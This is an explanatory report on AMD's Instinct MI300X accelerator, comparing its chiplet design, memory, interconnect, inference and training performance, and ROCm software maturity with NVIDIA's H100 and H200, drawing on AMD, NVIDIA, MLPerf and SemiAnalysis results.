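# AMD Instinct MI300X: design, performance, software and sales

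## How the MI300X is built and how it compares with the H100 on paper

The AMD Instinct MI300X is a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) for training and running large AI models. AMD (2023) announced its availability on 6 December 2023 and compared it with the H100, NVIDIA's competing GPU at the time. On paper, the MI300X beat the H100 in memory and computing speed, but its connections to other GPUs were weaker than their headline figure suggests.

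The MI300X and H100 are AI accelerators, chips that do one kind of arithmetic in bulk. A language model is mostly a set of very large tables of numbers, called parameters or weights, and most of its computing consists of multiplying such tables together, which is called general matrix multiplication, or GEMM. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. Inference depends heavily on memory, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains. In the first phase, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and uses each weight for many tokens (words or pieces of words), so arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second phase, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each token, while much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle. Buyers therefore look at how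 much memory sits next to the processor, how fast the chip can read data from it (the bandwidth), and how many trillions of operations the chip performs per second (TFLOP/s).

NVIDIA was the practical supplier for most buyers in 2023. Even in 2024, AMD's share of the data-centre GPU market was in the middle single digits, in percent, according to *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), an article from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. A customer with one supplier has little leverage over price or delivery, so a second supplier had some value regardless of how fast its chips were. The MI300X was also expected to cost less, as was the Ethernet networking usually used with it.

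Software tied customers to NVIDIA too. Programs use a GPU through a platform of drivers, compilers and ready-made routines, called CUDA for NVIDIA's chips and ROCm for AMD's. AMD's white paper on CDNA 3, the architecture of the MI300 family, describes ROCm as an open-source stack on top of HIP, a language close to C++ that lets the same code run on GPUs from AMD and other makers. ROCm also has libraries above HIP for particular jobs: rocBLAS for matrix arithmetic, MIOpen for the common operations of neural networks, and RCCL for communication between GPUs. Most AI researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the libraries for whichever chip it finds, so in principle the same model runs on both makes. How well it runs depends on the work that has gone into each routine for each chip. Patel and colleagues call NVIDIA's lead in that work the "CUDA moat".

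### The package, layer by layer

The MI300X consists of a dozen pieces of silicon, or chiplets, in one package that programs normally see as a single processor. Four input-output dies, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on a 6-nanometre process, form the bottom layer. They hold the memory controllers, the largest cache and the connections to the outside. Each has two compute dies on top, eight in all, which TSMC makes on a more advanced 5-nanometre process. Eight blocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside this stack in the same package. Each block is a pile of memory chips with a very short and very wide connection to the processor. The dies contain about 153 billion transistors in total, and the package is rated at 750 W.

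Each compute die has 40 compute units, the cores that do the arithmetic. AMD disables two on each die so it can sell dies with small flaws. That leaves 38 per die and 304 on the package.

Between the cores and the HBM are three levels of cache, fast memory that holds recently used data. Each compute unit has its own 32 KB data cache (L1). The 38 units on a die share 4 MB (L2), which makes 32 MB across the eight dies. All the compute units share 256 MB on the input-output dies, which AMD calls Infinity Cache. Published figures for the L2 vary, partly because AMD's own specification table lists only 4 MB, the amount on one die. Smith and Alla (2024), in *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*, a conference talk by two of AMD's engineers, list it as eight caches of 4 MB. They give a lower speed for the Infinity Cache than the white paper does, 14.7 TB/s against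 17.2 TB/s. The two figures probably assume different clock speeds, since the cache has 128 channels, each 64 bytes wide, which gives 17.2 TB/s at 2.1 GHz and 14.7 TB/s at 1.8 GHz.

Each HBM stack holds 24 GB and has 1,024 data lines, each running at 5.2 billion bits per second. The MI300X has eight stacks, which give it 192 GB of memory. Its memory bandwidth is 8,192 lines × 5.2 Gbit/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5.325 TB/s, which AMD rounds to 5.3.

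Computing speed depends on the number format. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits. FP8 uses 8, which halves the memory needed but loses precision. One variant of FP8 gives more bits to range and suits training, while the other gives more to precision and suits inference. An MI300X compute unit performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle in BF16 and 4,096 in FP8. The chip's peak in BF16 is therefore 304 units × 2,048 operations × 2.1 GHz, or 1,307 TFLOP/s, and its peak in FP8 is 2,615 TFLOP/s. AMD says in the endnotes to its launch presentation that the calculation uses the chip's highest clock speed. It also assumes that every unit is busy in every cycle, which no real program achieves.

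### What chiplets gain and what they cost

Designers divide a processor in this way mainly because a lithography machine can expose only about 860 square millimetres of silicon at once. The H100 and H200 share a die design that is already close to this limit. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres, compared with 815 for the V100, 826 for the A100, and two dies of about 800 each for the B200. NVIDIA therefore responded to the same limit in a similar way, one generation after the H100.

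Small dies have other advantages. A serious defect ruins one small die rather than a whole processor, and AMD can reserve the newer process for the parts that do arithmetic. The layout also leaves room for memory, since each of the four input-output dies connects to two HBM stacks. AMD could also reuse the parts in a second product, the MI300A for scientific computing, which has three CPU dies in place of two of the eight compute dies.

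Data on the far side of the package takes longer to reach because it has to cross one or more die boundaries. Fan and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one at NVIDIA, measured the delay by having a single thread on each compute die read the same million memory addresses without using the caches. The first die took about 707 clock cycles to read memory in its own quarter of the package, about 817 for each of two other quarters, and 926 for the last, 31% longer than for the nearest. Each quarter holds a quarter of the addresses, so data spread evenly over the memory takes about 817 cycles to read on average, some 16% more than if it were all in the nearest quarter.

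Their figures show that the H200, which is a single large die, also has uneven memory latency. NVIDIA splits its cache and memory into two halves, and a read takes about 490 cycles in the near half and 655 in the far half, a gap of 34%. The two companies' chips run at different clock speeds, so their cycle counts should not be compared directly, but in relative terms the MI300X is no more uneven than the H200, which weakens the case against chiplets. The main drawback of splitting the MI300X into several dies is added delay, as the fabric between them has enough bandwidth for memory traffic. Smith and Alla give 4.8 TB/s and 6 TB/s for the connections across the middle of the package, depending on which way it is divided, while evenly spread reads at full memory speed would send about 2.7 TB/s across.

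Each of the MI300X's eight compute dies has its own 4 MB L2 cache, so a read that finds its data there never leaves the die. In the tests in Chips and Cheese's *Testing AMD’s Giant MI300X* (2024), the combined L2 bandwidth was in the same range as that of the first-level caches on the PCIe version of the H100. But a die can use only its own L2, and data that all eight dies need takes up space in all eight caches.

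Users can also divide the GPU into as many as eight smaller ones, one per compute die, each running its own queries. They can divide the memory into four parts to keep data near the cores that use it. This helps with small models but not with a model that needs the whole chip. For the next generation, the MI350 series, AMD reduced the input-output dies from four to two, which it said was to lower latency and improve efficiency.

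### The specifications side by side

The table compares AMD's figures for the MI300X with NVIDIA's datasheet figures for the H100 and its specifications for the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Both NVIDIA columns are for the SXM model, which is made for eight-GPU servers.

| | MI300X | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
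| BF16 speed, dense | 1,307 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| FP8 speed, dense | 2,615 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| Maximum power | 750 W | 700 W | 700 W |
| Launch | available December 2023 | announced March 2022 | announced November 2023 |

NVIDIA's own sheets show computing speeds twice as high as the dense figures because they assume sparsity, which lets the chip skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, lists both values for the H200: 990 TFLOP/s in BF16 without sparsity and 1,979 with it. AMD's chip has the same feature, which also doubles its listed speed. Comparing AMD's dense figure with NVIDIA's sparse one makes AMD's chip look about a third slower, when its dense figure is actually about a third higher than NVIDIA's.

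Like for like, the MI300X has 2.4 times the memory of the H100, 1.58 times the bandwidth and 1.32 times the BF16 speed, for 7% more power. Against the H200, the memory advantage falls to 1.36 times and the bandwidth advantage to 1.10 times. The BF16 speed advantage stays at 1.32 times because NVIDIA changed only the memory. NVIDIA (2023) published an H200 datasheet in November, and AMD cited figures from it in a footnote to the December launch release, but the comparisons in the body of the release were with the H100.

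Which of these ratios matters depends on the workload. Patel and Singh divide a chip's computing speed by its memory bandwidth to find how many operations it must perform per byte fetched before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. In BF16, the result is about 246 for the MI300X, 295 for the H100 and 206 for the H200. Decode attention performs far fewer operations per byte than any of these, so the bandwidth ratio matters, and the MI300X's lead over the H200 is 10% on paper. Training and prefill involve large matrix multiplications, so the relevant figure is the 1.32 ratio of computing speeds, provided both chips come equally close to their peaks. Patel and colleagues found in 2024 that the MI300X fell much further short of its peak than Nvidia's chip did.

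### Eight GPUs in one server

Both companies' chips usually go into servers, or nodes, of eight. When a model is too large for one GPU, or too slow on it, engineers commonly use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs add these results together before going on. This exchange, a collective operation, happens many times in each pass through the model, so the links between the GPUs matter a good deal.

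AMD connects each GPU directly to the other seven. The package has eight ports, two on each input-output die; seven lead to the other GPUs and one to the host processor. Each port has 16 lanes running at 32 Gbit/s, which gives 64 GB/s in each direction. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of the chip's power use, reports the same figure. The seven GPU links together provide 448 GB/s each way, or 896 GB/s counting both directions. This is about half a percent less than the 900 GB/s NVIDIA quotes for its own links, NVLink, which also counts both directions.

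Patel and colleagues pointed out that this similarity means little. NVIDIA's eight GPUs connect through four switch chips, and any one of them can send to any other at the full 450 GB/s. An MI300X can send only 64 GB/s to any single partner, and reaches 448 GB/s only when sending to all seven at once. If two GPUs share a model, each uses only one of its seven links to exchange data with the other. If four share it, each uses three links, for 3 × 64 = 192 GB/s (Patel and colleagues print 189).

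A rough calculation gives an idea of the consequences. Take a model of 70 billion parameters with 80 layers, in which each token is a list of 8,192 BF16 numbers, and give it a prompt of 2,048 tokens. With the usual two exchanges per layer, the GPUs have to add up about 34 MB of partial results 160 times. Among *n* GPUs, each must send at least 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times that amount per exchange. Leaving out start-up delays, the exchanges for the whole prompt take:

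| GPUs sharing the model | MI300X, usable rate per GPU | H100 or H200, usable rate per GPU | MI300X, total exchange time | H100 or H200, total exchange time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 84 ms | 12 ms |
| 4 | 192 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 42 ms | 18 ms |
| 8 | 448 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 21 ms | 21 ms |

On AMD's design, the exchange time halves whenever the number of GPUs doubles, because more links come into use, so two GPUs is the worst case. The arithmetic for this prompt would take two MI300Xs about 110 ms at peak speed and two H100s about 145 ms. The MI300Xs would therefore save 35 ms on arithmetic, but their exchanges would take 72 ms longer. Software can hide part of that delay by computing and sending at the same time, but it can't reliably hide all of it. With eight GPUs, the two designs look equal at 21 ms, except that NVIDIA's switches can add the partial results themselves.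 Each GPU then sends its partial result only once, which would cut the exchange time to about 12 ms.

Narrow links are less of a problem in decode, where a single new token involves only 16 KB per exchange and the delay in starting a transfer matters more than bandwidth, although the volume grows with the number of conversations the server handles together. AMD's direct wiring also needs no switch chips, and it suits collective operations that use all eight GPUs, which AMD singles out in its white paper. It is weaker when only two or four GPUs work together, but the MI300X's large memory partly makes up for this. At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example takes up 140 GB. It needs at least two H100s and almost fills an H200, but it fits on one MI300X with about 50 GB to spare, which then needs no exchange with other GPUs.

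## Running models: what the large memory gains

The 50 GB left over on that one MI300X hold users' conversations. This memory determines how many users the chip can serve at once, which largely sets how many tokens it produces per second.

### How spare memory turns into users

Memory bandwidth limits decode and computing speed limits prefill, both by wide margins. To produce one token with the 70-billion-parameter model in BF16, an MI300X needs 26 ms to read the weights at full bandwidth, but only about 0.1 ms to do the arithmetic (two operations per weight) at peak speed. Prefill of a 2,048-token prompt needs the same 26 ms of reading but about 220 ms of arithmetic.

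Batching means serving many users together, so that the GPU reads the weights from memory once and uses them for the next token of every conversation. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024), a study from Argonne National Laboratory, tested this on NVIDIA's older A100 with a model of 8 billion parameters. It found that at a length of 2,048 tokens, a batch of 64 gave 26.6 times the throughput of a single request.

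Each conversation in the batch needs its own KV cache, which stores the keys and values the model uses to produce later tokens. Without it, the GPU would have to recompute them for the whole text at every step. These caches must fit in the memory not used by the weights.

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. (NVIDIA's published build settings for Llama 2 70B, which has the same layout, list these dimensions.) At two bytes per number, each token takes up 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes of cache, or about 0.33 MB. The table shows how much cache fits in memory alongside the 140 GB of weights, and how fast a single user could receive tokens if reading the weights were the only delay.

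| | Spare memory | Tokens of KV cache | Conversations of 4,096 tokens | Single-user ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 1 GB | 3,000 | 0 | 34 |
| One MI300X | 52 GB | 159,000 | 38 | 38 |
| Two H100s | 20 GB | 61,000 | 14 | 48 |
| Two H200s | 142 GB | 433,000 | 105 | 69 |
| Two MI300Xs | 244 GB | 745,000 | 181 | 76 |

A single user's maximum speed is memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, which is 38 tokens per second on one MI300X (5.3 TB/s ÷ 140 GB). Two H100s have more combined bandwidth, so they would answer a single user faster. The MI300X produces more tokens in total when there are many users. With 38 conversations, it reads 191 GB of weights and cache in 36 ms and produces 38 tokens, or about 1,060 per second. The two H100s read 159 GB in 24 ms and produce 14 tokens, or about 590 per second, so each H100 produces less than a third as many tokens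 per second as the MI300X.

These are upper limits. No program reaches full bandwidth, and the example leaves out prefill, communication between the two H100s and the memory that the serving software needs. The result also depends on how much of the memory the weights fill. If all eight GPUs in a server share one copy of the model, the MI300Xs have 1,396 GB left after loading the weights and the H100s have 500 GB, a ratio of 2.8. In FP8 the weights shrink to 70 GB and fit on a single H100.

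DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is at the other extreme, with about 670 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need any of them. In FP8 the weights take about 670 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little for the weights alone, so their owner needs a second server or a smaller number format. Eight MI300Xs have 1,536 GB, which leaves about 866 GB for users' conversations. Eight H200s, with 1,128 GB, can also hold the model.

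### AMD's launch claims and NVIDIA's rebuttal

At the launch in December 2023, AMD claimed that the MI300X had up to 1.6 times the H100's throughput on BLOOM 176B, an open model from 2022. The comparison used servers with eight GPUs each and requests with 1,948 input tokens and 100 output tokens. AMD tuned the batch size on each system for the highest throughput.

Patel and Nishball (2023), in *AMD MI300 Performance*, explained why this test suited AMD. BLOOM takes up a little over 350 GB, and the long prompts fill the remaining memory on the H100s, so they must run smaller batches. BLOOM also predates the now common practice of letting several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values, and stores about 4 MB per token, twelve times as much as Llama 3 70B. By that figure, the H100 server had room for about 35 requests and the MI300X server for about 144. A batch four times as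 large brought only 1.6 times the throughput, probably because 95% of the tokens were prompt, and arithmetic speed limits prompt processing. Patel and Nishball called the gain "a real advantage" but considered the workload an edge case.

AMD's second claim was a 1.4-fold advantage in latency, the time a user waits for the answer, on Llama 2 70B with one request at a time. Both servers ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Patel and Nishball found this claim more realistic than the first because the chip has about 60% more bandwidth, and they expected the H200 to perform similarly.

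NVIDIA soon replied that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster". NVIDIA ran the model in FP8 with its own serving software, TensorRT-LLM. Eight H100s answered a single request in 1.7 seconds. With a limit of 2.5 seconds per response, they could batch requests and complete more than five per second, compared with less than one without batching. NVIDIA calculated its MI300X figure by multiplying its own vLLM result for the H100 by the speed-up AMD had claimed, without measuring an MI300X.

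Real systems fall far short of the ceilings above. At full bandwidth, eight H100s would take about a third of a second to read 70 GB of weights 128 times, once for each token of the answer, and prefill at peak speed would add about 0.02 seconds. NVIDIA's tuned software took 1.7 seconds, nearly five times as long.

AMD (2023) objected on 15 December that NVIDIA had changed the software, the number format and the measure, from latency to throughput. In AMD's new results, its lead with vLLM on both chips had grown from 1.4 to 2.1 times. When NVIDIA's chip ran TensorRT-LLM instead, AMD's lead was 1.3 times in the same 16-bit format, and the two chips were comparable when NVIDIA's used FP8. The gain with vLLM came from software within about a month, which suggests how unfinished AMD's software had been at launch. But AMD again sent one request at a time, so its results did not address NVIDIA's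 figures for batched requests, which matter more to a company serving many users.

### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark suite from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests themselves under common rules and review one another's submissions. AIwire (2024) describes two modes. In offline mode, the system has all the questions at once and may batch them freely. In server mode, questions arrive as they would from users, and the system must produce the first token within 2 seconds and later ones at intervals of at most 200 ms.

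AMD first submitted MI300X results in version 4.1, in August 2024, with four entries on Llama 2 70B. The table combines the results TechSpot reported for eight MI300Xs and eight H100s with those NVIDIA published for eight H200s at 700 W each.

| | Server, tokens per second | Offline, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 21,028 | 23,514 |
| MI300X with a newer host processor | 22,021 | 24,110 |
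| H100 | 21,605 | 24,525 |
| H200 | 29,228 | 31,303 |

The MI300X came within 3% of the H100 in server mode and 4% in offline mode, a respectable first result but well below what one would expect from its specifications. The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory but was 35% faster in server mode, so larger and faster memory improved performance on this test. The MI300X has even larger and faster memory than the H200 but did not beat the H100. It must have lost the advantage elsewhere, most likely because its software used less of its computing speed. Companies also choose which tests to enter, and only NVIDIA systems ran Mixtral 8x7B, the mixture-of-experts model that was new in that round.

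Later MI300X entries tested how well multiple servers work together. In April 2025, the data-centre hardware company MangoBoost submitted a result from four MI300X servers, which AMD called record-breaking. In version 6.0, a year later, Dell and MangoBoost combined MI300Xs with two newer AMD chips, the MI325X and MI355X. StorageReview reports that this system reached 141,521 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B in server mode, and The Decoder reports that its machines were in the United States and Korea. The result shows that operators can run MI300Xs alongside newer chips, but the MI300Xs' contribution can't be determined from the combined figure. For version 6.1, in September 2026, AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* lists instructions for reproducing its results on the MI355X, MI350X and MI350P, but not the MI300X.

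### SemiAnalysis's test of May 2025

A server can usually produce more tokens in total by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer. A single throughput figure does not show this tradeoff. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, therefore raised the number of simultaneous users step by step and recorded throughput per GPU against the time a user waits for a complete answer. That time is the delay before the first token plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the interval between them.

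The tests covered three models: Llama 3 70B in a 16-bit format, Llama 3 405B in FP8 and DeepSeek V3 in FP8. Each ran with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, as in chat or translation; 1,000 in and 4,000 out, as in reasoning; and 4,000 in and 1,000 out, as in summarising. The Llama models ran on vLLM, and on the H200 also on TensorRT-LLM. DeepSeek V3 ran on SGLang, another open-source serving program. For each case the testers tried every practical way of splitting the model across the GPUs in one server. Four MI300Xs could hold the 405B model, for instance, while it took all eight H100s in a server.

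| Model | MI300X against H100 | MI300X against H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Behind in chat at low latency and in most summarising; ahead in reasoning | Mostly behind |
| Llama 3 405B | Ahead | Ahead of vLLM in parts of all three tasks; behind TensorRT-LLM in most |
| DeepSeek V3 | H100 server could not hold the model | Behind at every latency in all three tasks |

After loading the 405B model's 405 GB of weights, eight H100s have 235 GB left to serve users, while eight MI300Xs have 1,131 GB. The test results match this difference. In reasoning, where long answers fill the cache, the H100 reached less than half the throughput of the other chips. In summarising, it levelled off at around 350 tokens per second per GPU.

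The H200's performance depended heavily on its software. With vLLM, it was slower than the MI300X in 405B chat at latencies below 40 seconds. With NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, it served almost 1,000 tokens per second per GPU within a latency of 150 seconds, and its throughput was still rising as users increased. The H200 thus achieved more with 141 GB of memory than the MI300X did with 192 GB and open software. Chen and colleagues attributed this to better memory control, which let TensorRT-LLM keep more of the memory in use.

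The article counts DeepSeek V3 among the models on which the MI300X beat the H100, but only because the H100 could not run it on one server. The H200 could, and it beat the MI300X throughout. The MI300X's lower cost to own and run partly made up for this. On Llama 3 70B, the MI300X and its successor, the MI325X, were the cheapest per token when users wanted very fast answers. On 405B chat, the MI300X cost about as much per token as an H200 with vLLM. For DeepSeek V3, it was competitive on cost only when summarising at medium to high latencies. These figures apply to companies that own their GPUs; high rental prices for AMD's chips cancelled the saving for short-term renters.

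Cloud companies provided the machines for SemiAnalysis's test, and engineers from AMD and NVIDIA supplied their best settings and fixed bugs. With that help, neither chip is likely to have run badly by accident, though users without it would probably get lower performance from both. Each run took 60 to 120 hours and the serving programs changed almost weekly, so software versions varied.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

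The test covered single servers, but by 2025 the large AI laboratories no longer served their models that way. When the same GPUs do both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts decode, and users who are partway through receiving an answer have to wait. In disaggregated serving, one group of GPUs does only prefill and sends the finished KV cache to a second group, which does only decode. In the Llama example, the cache for a 2,048-token prompt is about 0.7 GB. The operator can choose the number of GPUs for each phase and tune the prefill group for arithmetic and the decode group for bandwidth.

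NVIDIA released Dynamo, an open-source framework for this technique, in spring 2025, while AMD's chips had no open-source equivalent. Chen and colleagues blamed a shortage of machines inside AMD, since developing the technique requires many connected servers. They estimated that AMD's developers had about 4,000 MI300Xs, rented for about $13 million a quarter, in a quarter when the company spent about $750 million on share buybacks. AMD was planning to lend SGLang's developers 16 MI300X servers to start the work.

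By February 2026, AMD had disaggregated serving working on the MI355X. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a round of SemiAnalysis's continuously updated benchmark, found that in FP8 the MI355X with disaggregated serving was competitive with NVIDIA's B200 when both used SGLang, but the B200 was ahead when it used TensorRT-LLM. When AMD's engineers combined disaggregation with FP4, a 4-bit format, the MI355X fell well behind, because optimisations that worked separately did not work well together. The MI300X, which has no FP4 hardware, made only marginal gains in that round on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B.

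The shortage of machines continued. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that in July AMD had enough GPUs for work on single servers but nowhere near enough for work across several. AMD also announced a deal with the chip company Cerebras to split prefill and decode between the two companies' hardware for very fast responses.

In August, SemiAnalysis added a test that replays coding sessions by AI agents. SemiAnalysis still had the MI300X in its fleet, but the published comparisons mostly covered newer chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that disaggregation on the MI355X helped slightly under heavy load but made low-latency service worse. It concluded that AMD had some way to go before disaggregation was viable for realistic work.

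Agents also increase memory use. The median request in the test's DeepSeek V4 runs had 88,000 input tokens. In the Llama 3 70B example, a request of that length would use 29 GB, which is more than two H100s have free and over half of what one MI300X has free. Operators can move inactive conversations to the server's ordinary memory, but AMD's software did this inefficiently. Until version 7.14, ROCm lacked a function for copying many blocks in one batch.

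### Accuracy on ROCm

A model should give nearly the same answers on any chip, but each platform has its own routines for the arithmetic, and a fault in one can change the output without stopping the program. Speed tests miss such faults because they count tokens without checking whether they are right. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues found that a quarter of the models they tested failed accuracy tests on AMD's chips, and that most scored worse there than on NVIDIA's. They traced this to numerical faults in the routines and to a lack of continuous integration (CI), the automatic tests that run on every change to a program. AMD had run no nightly accuracy tests until three weeks earlier, when SemiAnalysis reported the problem, and its CI for SGLang covered less than a tenth of what NVIDIA's did.

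AMD had expanded its testing by 2026, but unevenly. Its engineers set AMD's July event as the deadline for matching at least 90% of NVIDIA's coverage in the vLLM tests that can block a faulty change. Shan and colleagues report that progress reversed shortly before the event, after AMD's leadership moved GPUs away from the team.

SemiAnalysis now checks accuracy for every result in its benchmark. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault that developers had to repair in SGLang on ROCm. The program could reuse a KV cache slot while a conversation still needed its contents, which produced wrong output at normal speed. A test with a single 8,000-token prompt would have missed the fault, because it occurred only when long conversations competed for the same memory.

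## Training models: the December 2024 tests and AMD's response

Training runs on the same ROCm software as inference but uses more of it. In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), then work backwards through the layers to calculate how every weight should change (the backward pass). They add up these changes across GPUs and update the weights. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The backward pass also needs routines that inference doesn't use, and in 2024 several of these were slow or broken on the MI300X.

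### Four software builds against NVIDIA's public release

Patel and colleagues spent five months comparing training on the MI300X, H100 and H200, and published the results on 22 December 2024. Six cloud companies supplied the computers. The testers shared their code and interim results with both chip makers and gave them until 25 November to send corrections. NVIDIA assigned one engineer, who had little to do because the testers found no faults in NVIDIA's software. Several AMD teams worked on the faults the testers reported.

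NVIDIA's chips ran only public releases. The MI300X ran four builds:

- the stable public release of PyTorch 2.5.1, the kind of version most users install;
- the public nightly build of 19 December, a preview of the next release;
- a custom build of 25 November, which a senior AMD engineer put together for the test and which took about five hours to compile;
- a development build of 21 December, which used code AMD had not yet merged into its own main branch.

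AMD asked for the development build a few days before the planned publication date of 20 December, and SemiAnalysis postponed the article to include it.

The tests covered four models. GPT 1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, represented the small experiments that researchers run before a large training run. Llama 3 8B and four layers of Llama 3 70B represented popular larger models. Mistral 7B is about as large as Llama 3 8B but uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of the preceding text.

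### Matrix multiplication

The testers first measured GEMM on its own. They used matrix sizes from Meta's training of Llama 70B, cleared the cache between runs and took the median speed.

| | MI300X | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, measured | about 620 TFLOP/s | about 720 TFLOP/s |
| BF16, share of peak | 47% | 73% |
| FP8, measured | about 990 TFLOP/s | about 1,280 TFLOP/s |
| FP8, share of peak | 38% | 65% |

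Even with AMD's custom build, the MI300X was 14% slower than NVIDIA's chips in BF16 and 23% slower in FP8. If it had achieved the same share of its peak throughput as NVIDIA's chips, it would have reached about 950 TFLOP/s in BF16 and been a third faster than they were. Another benchmark circulating at the time showed the MI300X performing close to the H100, but it left data in the cache between runs and reported the best run instead of a typical one.

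### Whole models, on one server and on several

On a single server, the result depended on AMD's build.

| Model | Public release, nightly and November build, BF16 | December development build, BF16 | November build, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 1.5B | Behind H100 and H200 | Behind H100 and H200 | Fairly close to H100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Behind H100 and H200 | Ahead of H100 and H200 | Fairly close to H100 |
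| Llama 3 70B, four layers | Behind H100 and H200 | Ahead of H100 and H200 | Far behind |
| Mistral 7B | Behind by a factor of more than 2.5 | Slightly behind H100 | About half the speed of H100 |

The development build also beat the H100 on Llama 3 8B in FP8, but not the H200. FP8 training did not work on AMD's public releases.

Training large models takes many servers, and the MI300X fell behind again in multi-server tests. With two servers of each kind, the H100 was 10 to 25% faster, and the gap grew as more servers joined. (The testers had only one H200 server.) The testers also timed the collective operations themselves. When 32 GPUs summed their results in messages of realistic size, 16 to 256 MiB, the MI300X ran at half the speed of the H100. Three other common collective operations took two to four times as long as on the H100.

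### What was wrong with the software

AMD has two libraries for matrix multiplication, rocBLAS and hipBLASLt, and had optimised hipBLASLt better for the MI300X. For a couple of months in the summer of 2024, one PyTorch multiplication command used hipBLASLt by default, but the one in most models used rocBLAS. The same multiplication ran at different speeds depending on which command the programmer chose. AMD corrected the default after SemiAnalysis reported the problem.

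Attention performed worse. AMD's documentation recommended PyTorch's built-in attention routine, but for about two months that summer it ran at less than 20 TFLOP/s on the MI300X, about 1.5% of the chip's BF16 peak. Patel and colleagues thought an ordinary modern CPU would have finished the backward pass sooner. They say nobody at AMD noticed until a user's detailed timing showed that the backward pass took far longer than twice the forward pass.

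AMD was slow to release some fixes. Attention, for example, crashed when a program also used PyTorch's compiler, which merges a model's operations into faster code. AMD fixed this in its internal version on 30 May but did not release the fix publicly until October, after someone pointed out the fault.

The poor results on Mistral 7B came from a separate problem with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that Meta released in August 2024. It generates fast code for unusual kinds of attention and can speed up sliding-window attention 10 to 20 times. FlexAttention worked on NVIDIA's chips from the start, but on the MI300X it had numerous faults, including some that stopped models from learning properly, until a few days before the article appeared.

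Even when AMD's software ran, users had to tune it. A matrix library contains many algorithms and chooses one based on the size of the matrices. AMD's library chose badly for most sizes, while NVIDIA's usually chose well. AMD offered an experimental setting that tried out the algorithms on the user's own machine. This took one to two hours for a language model, and users had to repeat it after any small change to the code, a serious nuisance for researchers who change their code all day. In one case the setting also leaked more than 25 GB of the chip's memory.

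These faults lasted so long mainly because too few people, inside AMD or outside it, were training models on its chips. AMD said in 2024 that it ran more than 200,000 tests every night, but *AMD 2.0*, a follow-up article by Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), reports that PyTorch's own continuous integration system had no MI300Xs before December 2024. Meta, PyTorch's main maintainer, used the MI300X for inference but not for serious training, so its engineers did not run into the training faults. AMD's team for RCCL, the library for communication between GPUs, had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while its counterpart at NVIDIA could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. TensorWave, a cloud company that had bought its GPUs from AMD, lent some back free of charge so that AMD's engineers could fix the software.

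### What better software could not fix

The MI300X went from behind the H100 to ahead of it on two Llama models within a month, on unchanged hardware, so software must explain much of the shortfall. Some of it also comes from the hardware design, which has slow links between pairs of GPUs in a server and no switches that can add up partial results.

Power also limits speed. A chip's peak speed assumes its highest clock, which it can't always hold under heavy load without exceeding its power rating. SemiAnalysis expected the later MI355X to run at least 20% slower in one number format than in another with the same peak, because power always limits AI chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that NVIDIA overstates its peak speeds and AMD overstates them more, and that AMD had admitted as much on its blog. The MI300X may therefore never have been able to reach the H100's 73% of peak,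 whatever its software. These tests don't show how much of the gap is due to physical limits.

The causes of the network results are harder to separate. Both designs give each GPU a 400 Gbit/s network card, so they have the same nominal speed. NVIDIA's own version of Ethernet performed nearly as well as InfiniBand, the specialised network in the H100 test, so Ethernet itself was not to blame, though that figure came from one of NVIDIA's internal clusters. Patel and colleagues blamed RCCL and the weak integration between AMD's software and other companies' network equipment. AMD planned to replace some of that equipment with its own network card, Pollara, in 2025.

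### How fair the test was

SemiAnalysis argued that readers should judge both companies by their public software releases, since almost nobody compiles PyTorch from unfinished code. That is the right standard for someone choosing a chip in December 2024, but the development build is better evidence for judging the chip itself. The testers expected that build's performance to reach public releases within three to six months, by which time NVIDIA would be selling its next generation, Blackwell.

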